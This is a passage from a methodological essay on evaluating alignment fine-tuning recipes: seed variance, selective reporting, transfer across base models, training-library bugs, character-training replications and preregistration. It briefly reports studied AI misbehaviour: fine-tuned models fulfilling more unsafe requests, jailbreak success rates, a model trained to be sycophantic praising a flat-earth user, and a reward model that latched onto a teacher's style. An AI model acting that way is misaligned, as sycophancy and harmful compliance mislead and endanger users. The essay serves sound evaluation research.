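All of these intervals concern one trained model. To learn about the recipe, the publisher has to train more than once. Suppose five runs with different seeds, tested on the same 200 prompts, end with harmful rates of 14%, 19%, 20%, 22% and 25%. Their mean is 20%, and their standard deviation is

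√((6² + 1² + 0² + 2² + 5²)/4) = 4.06 points.

Dividing the standard deviation by √5 gives a standard error of 1.82 points for the mean. With only five results, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the interval is 20% ± 5.0 points, or about 15% to 25%. The starting model's rate on these prompts was 30%, so the recipe lowers it by 5 to 15 points on average.

A user who follows the recipe once will get a single result, not the average. The 95% range for one more run is 20 ± 2.78 × 4.06 × √(1 + 1/5), or roughly 8% to 32%. That range includes the original 30%. The recipe works on average, but five runs can't rule out that a particular attempt will achieve nothing. (Both ranges assume that results follow a bell curve, which five numbers can't confirm.)

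Testing one trained model on more prompts cannot replace repeating the training. In this example, testing on 200 prompts could account for about 2.8 points of the spread, which leaves about 3 points for luck in training. A single run would then have a standard error of √(3² + 2.8²), or 4.1 points. Testing it on 20,000 prompts would lower that only to 3.0, because the extra prompts measure the same model more precisely but don't show whether its training run was lucky. Five runs, each tested on 200 fresh prompts, would lower the error to 1.8 points with a twentieth as many prompts in total.

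Random variation in training can noticeably change how harmful a fine-tuned model is. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two harmless datasets, five times each, changing only the seed. They counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. The largest gap was in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which fulfilled 73% with one seed and 82% with another. Part of that gap came from randomness in the answers, since repeated tests of a single model also varied. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, so a single run would have been enough to show that harmfulness increased, but not to measure reliably by how much.

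Other projects found the same problem in their own results. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually report. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* includes two runs of the same configuration that refused 20% and 40% of ten prompts after an attack. That difference is two answers, but it is as large as several of the differences between the methods the paper compares. New seeds also changed the verdict on RepNoise and TAR.

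Resampling a trained model's answers takes less compute than retraining it, but it doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. *SHARD* (2026) presents an alignment method tested on seven models. Several training runs for each model were too expensive, so the trained adapters for two of them were kept fixed and used to generate five answers to each of 50 prompts. The results barely changed, which shows that chance variation in generating answers doesn't explain the reported effects. The paper acknowledges that this is no substitute for retraining.

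### Picking the best result

Picking the best of several runs inflates a score, just as picking the best of several settings does. A publisher who released only the best of the five runs would report a fall of 16 points instead of 10. Choosing the best checkpoint from a single run also inflates the score, because scores go up and down during training. Retesting the chosen model on new prompts corrects that model's score, but a claim about the recipe has to use the average of all the runs.

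Selective reporting of tests is harder to correct. If a recipe has no effect and its publisher runs 20 independent tests, each with a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant improvement, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Retesting on new prompts would expose a false success, but readers can judge the overall pattern only if the publisher reports all 20 results.

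### Transfer to other starting models

Public safety data that helps one model can harm another. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) looked for ways to keep finished assistants safe while training them further on tasks such as school mathematics or medical exam questions. They did not test whether safety data could make an untrained model safe. In each experiment, safety examples made up 10% of the further training data, and the rest came from the new task.

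Some of the safety examples came from BeaverTails and some from AEGIS, both public sets of prompts and responses with safety labels. The researchers first removed every response labelled unsafe. In their own method, each model generated risky requests and answered them, and refusals replaced any answers a classifier flagged. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on four safety tests, averaged over five tasks with three runs each.

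| Safety data mixed into later training | OLMo 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any later training | 0.60 | 3.73 | 12.39 | 37.25 |
| None | 0.95 | 6.28 | 16.41 | 45.54 |
| AEGIS | 2.53 | 3.62 | 11.78 | 12.81 |
| BeaverTails | 14.01 | 31.60 | 42.21 | 43.42 |
| The model's own examples | 0.50 | 0.58 | 10.70 | 13.68 |

With BeaverTails, Llama 3 gave five times as many harmful answers as it did with no safety data. Its results typically varied by about 2 points from run to run, so chance can't explain the 25-point rise. AEGIS helped Mistral greatly but made OLMo 2 slightly worse. Its benefit for Llama 3 is uncertain, because the 2.7-point fall in harmful answers is not much larger than the variation between runs.

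Fang and colleagues blame low-quality or noisy examples in the public datasets, which is plausible because the BeaverTails crowdworkers often disagreed about what was safe. Alternatively, imitating the BeaverTails answers may have taught Llama 3 to engage with requests it used to refuse, because those answers came from Alpaca-7B, a much less careful assistant. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also doesn't contradict the original BeaverTails result, in which training with people's rankings of the answers improved Alpaca-7B itself. But it does show that adding BeaverTails to a modern assistant's training data as a precaution may make the assistant worse.

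Side effects can differ between models even when the intended effect transfers. In Open Character Training, the loving persona gave three models similar preferences among traits, but accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 54.7% to 47.4% in Qwen, hardly changed in Llama (45.9% to 45.4%) and rose from 43.9% to 46.6% in Gemma. A publisher who had tested only Llama would have missed the drop in Qwen. The intended effect can also weaken in transfer, as it did when OpenAI tested another group's alignment documents and much of the benefit disappeared.

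Chang and colleagues measured how much a safety result depends on the starting model. They took base models from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset, and gave each model the same safety training with two seeds, producing 150 models. The pretraining dataset accounted for 49% of the variation in how often jailbreaks succeeded, the individual pretraining run for 32%, and the safety-training seed for 19%. The uncertainty ranges are wide, and no model had more than 1 billion parameters.

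Even so, the result suggests that repeating a recipe with five seeds on one downloaded model may miss most of the variation. When the researchers ranked two pretraining datasets using one model from each, the order contradicted the average of all six models per dataset 23% of the time. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in the safety-training seed, but in 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs on the same data. A jailbreak test on one model is therefore a poor guide to which attacks will work on another, even if both had identical training data.

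*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared eight training methods in about 240 runs on Qwen 2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters, and found that the ranking of the methods reversed between model sizes. Twenty versions of DPO, each run with five seeds, differed by only about one percentage point. A publisher with a limited budget would probably learn more by testing two more starting models than by trying another version of DPO.

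### Differences between training libraries

Small groups usually train with shared software libraries, so one bug can affect many papers. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found two such bugs, described in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*. Training programs often split a batch of examples into pieces that fit in memory, then add up the changes computed from each piece before updating the weights. A bug in DeepSpeed, which TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory can all use, dropped every piece after the first when part of the work ran on the computer's main processor. A bug in OpenRLHF took an average for each piece and then averaged the results, so a piece with 10 tokens of answers counted as much as one with 1,000.

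Two bugs lowered the scores of a fine-tuned Qwen model, though the programs kept running and the loss kept falling. After the researchers fixed both bugs, the model's average score on six tests rose from 48.3 to 54.0. An independent library, verl, gave 53.8. Each figure is the average of three runs, and the runs differed by much less than the 5.7 points gained by fixing the bugs.

Several papers reported that their new training methods beat ordinary supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The methods ran in verl, which the DeepSpeed bug didn't affect, but some of the baselines came from software that had the bug. When the researchers corrected the baseline, the ordinary procedure averaged 57.0 on mathematics and beat all five published methods they compared, the best of which averaged 53.2. These tests measured reasoning rather than alignment, but the same kind of bug in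 a control run would make an alignment recipe look better than it is.

Tran and Dang checked a whole fine-tuning run by rebuilding it. They trained Qwen3 0.6B with LoRA on 168,574 medical questions and answers, once with the standard PyTorch software and once with a framework written from scratch. At 42 points during training, the two models' losses differed by only 0.13% on average. Reaching this agreement exposed 17 faults. The most damaging was in the chat format, the markers that show a model where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The new software used a generic format instead of the one Qwen had learned, which raised the loss about 500 times as much as two arithmetic errors did. Tran and Dang used only one seed and didn't test the model's behaviour, so the size of the effect on safety is unknown.

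Other projects have run into similar faults:

- *Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive* (2026) reports that two common tools formatted the same Qwen3 conversations differently, by about 20 tokens. A component of TRL also silently misidentified which parts of the conversation the model should learn from.
- *What Broke & Why* lists a fault in reinforcement learning with TRL in which the copy of the model that writes the responses never receives the updated weights. Training continues without a warning, and the model learns nothing.
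- *torchtune* (2026) notes that supervised fine-tuning, DPO and other methods often come in separate libraries. An experiment that compares two methods may therefore also be comparing two libraries.

In *AlignTune*, Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026) trained models with TRL and with Unsloth, a faster alternative, under identical settings and got similar final scores, which is somewhat reassuring. But Unsloth alters other software when it loads, so the order in which a program loads its libraries can change a run meant to use only TRL. The comparison also came from the developers of a toolkit designed to prevent this interference.

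Two checks catch many of these problems before training starts. The first runs the starting model on the same text in both programs and compares the losses, which agreed to six decimal places in Tran and Dang's case. The second compares the exact tokens each program produces for a few training examples. A publisher can make both checks possible by releasing the expected loss and a few fully formatted examples.

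### Replications of Open Character Training

Maiya and colleagues asked for independent studies of their training method and tests, and for replication with other judges. *Teaching AI to Embody Characters*, the larger of two attempts, trained Llama 3.1 8B 47 times, with nine or ten seeds for each of five personas, such as an astrophysicist, a counsellor and a sarcastic wit. The average score for fitting the persona rose from 0.57 to 0.79. Prompts designed to break the persona succeeded 35% of the time, down from 65%.

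The replication differs from the original in its author, constitutions, training service and tests. Its success despite these differences is good evidence for the broad idea that training on a constitution can give a small model a recognisable character, but much weaker evidence for the original paper's specific claims. The original began with DPO, whereas the replication began with the model's reflections on its character and ended with DPO, so the replication can't show whether introspection after DPO makes a persona more persistent. It also replaced the original's persona classifier and contests between traits with its own measures.

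Those measures are independent of the original team but not of the replication's author, who also designed the personas and the training. One looks easy to pass, because the untrained model already passed it 64% of the time, compared with 84% after training. Authenticity scores fell slightly, which fits poorly with the original finding that trained personas seem less exaggerated. The write-up also gives average scores without the spread between seeds, although 47 runs were enough to estimate it. The author suggests the method transfers to Qwen, but only the first training stage was complete on that model.

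A blog post, *Open Character Training: Does model size matter?*, follows the original more closely. It keeps DPO before introspection, and it repeats the classifier test and the contests between traits with fewer prompts and a different judge. After sycophancy training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's ranking of 144 traits correlated at 0.42 with its original ranking. The correlation was 0.70 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so the larger model changed less. The larger model praised a user who believed the Earth is flat, but it still gave the correct shape.

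This comparison is suggestive at best. The two models differ in Llama version as well as size. Each trait also appeared only about 28 times in the 2,000 contests, compared with more than 300 times in the original. That makes the rankings noisier, which lowers the correlation even if nothing has changed. The post supports the claim that the recipe changes a model's character, but raises a reasonable doubt about how strongly it would affect models much larger than the originals.

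### Registered tests, outside testers and null results

A publisher can reduce the temptation to pick favourable results by registering the tests in advance. Before training, they post a dated document that names the test prompts, the judge, the number of runs, the main score and the result that would count as failure. Chang and colleagues fixed each prediction, and the rule for interpreting it, before the experiment. They also identify an analysis they chose after seeing the data, so readers know to treat it more cautiously. Registration still allows exploratory analysis. It can't stop someone from running the experiment first and registering it afterwards.

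An outside tester who keeps the prompts private is a stronger safeguard, because the publisher can't choose training data or checkpoints to do well on those prompts. Two small groups could do this for each other by exchanging models and writing tests from each other's constitutions. That would take each group a few days and little computing. The tester would still need to know enough about the recipe to write relevant questions, and friendly groups may not look hard for failures in each other's models.

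Repeated training costs more, but often less than groups expect. The 47 character-training runs cost about $50 in total, though 440 were planned and the author stopped for lack of budget. With the spread in the worked example, three runs would give an interval of about 10 points either side of the mean, five runs about 5, and ten runs about 3. Three runs are hardly enough to detect a 10-point effect, and going from three to five is a better use of money than going from five to ten. The main control run also needs repeating, because its result varies by chance too. Repeating runs may be unaffordable for larger models, in which case the publisher should describe the result as coming from one run.

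Null results take little work to publish, but they are also easy to leave unpublished. If 40 groups each test a recipe that does nothing, about one will see a statistically significant improvement by chance. If only that group writes up its result, readers will find one success and no failures. The blog post on model size sets a good example by describing a reinforcement-learning version that failed. At first the model picked up stock phrases and short answers instead of a deeper character, and after changes to the training it didn't become sycophantic at all. The author traced the problem to a reward model that had learned to recognise the teacher's style. Reporting this could save another group from repeating the experiment.
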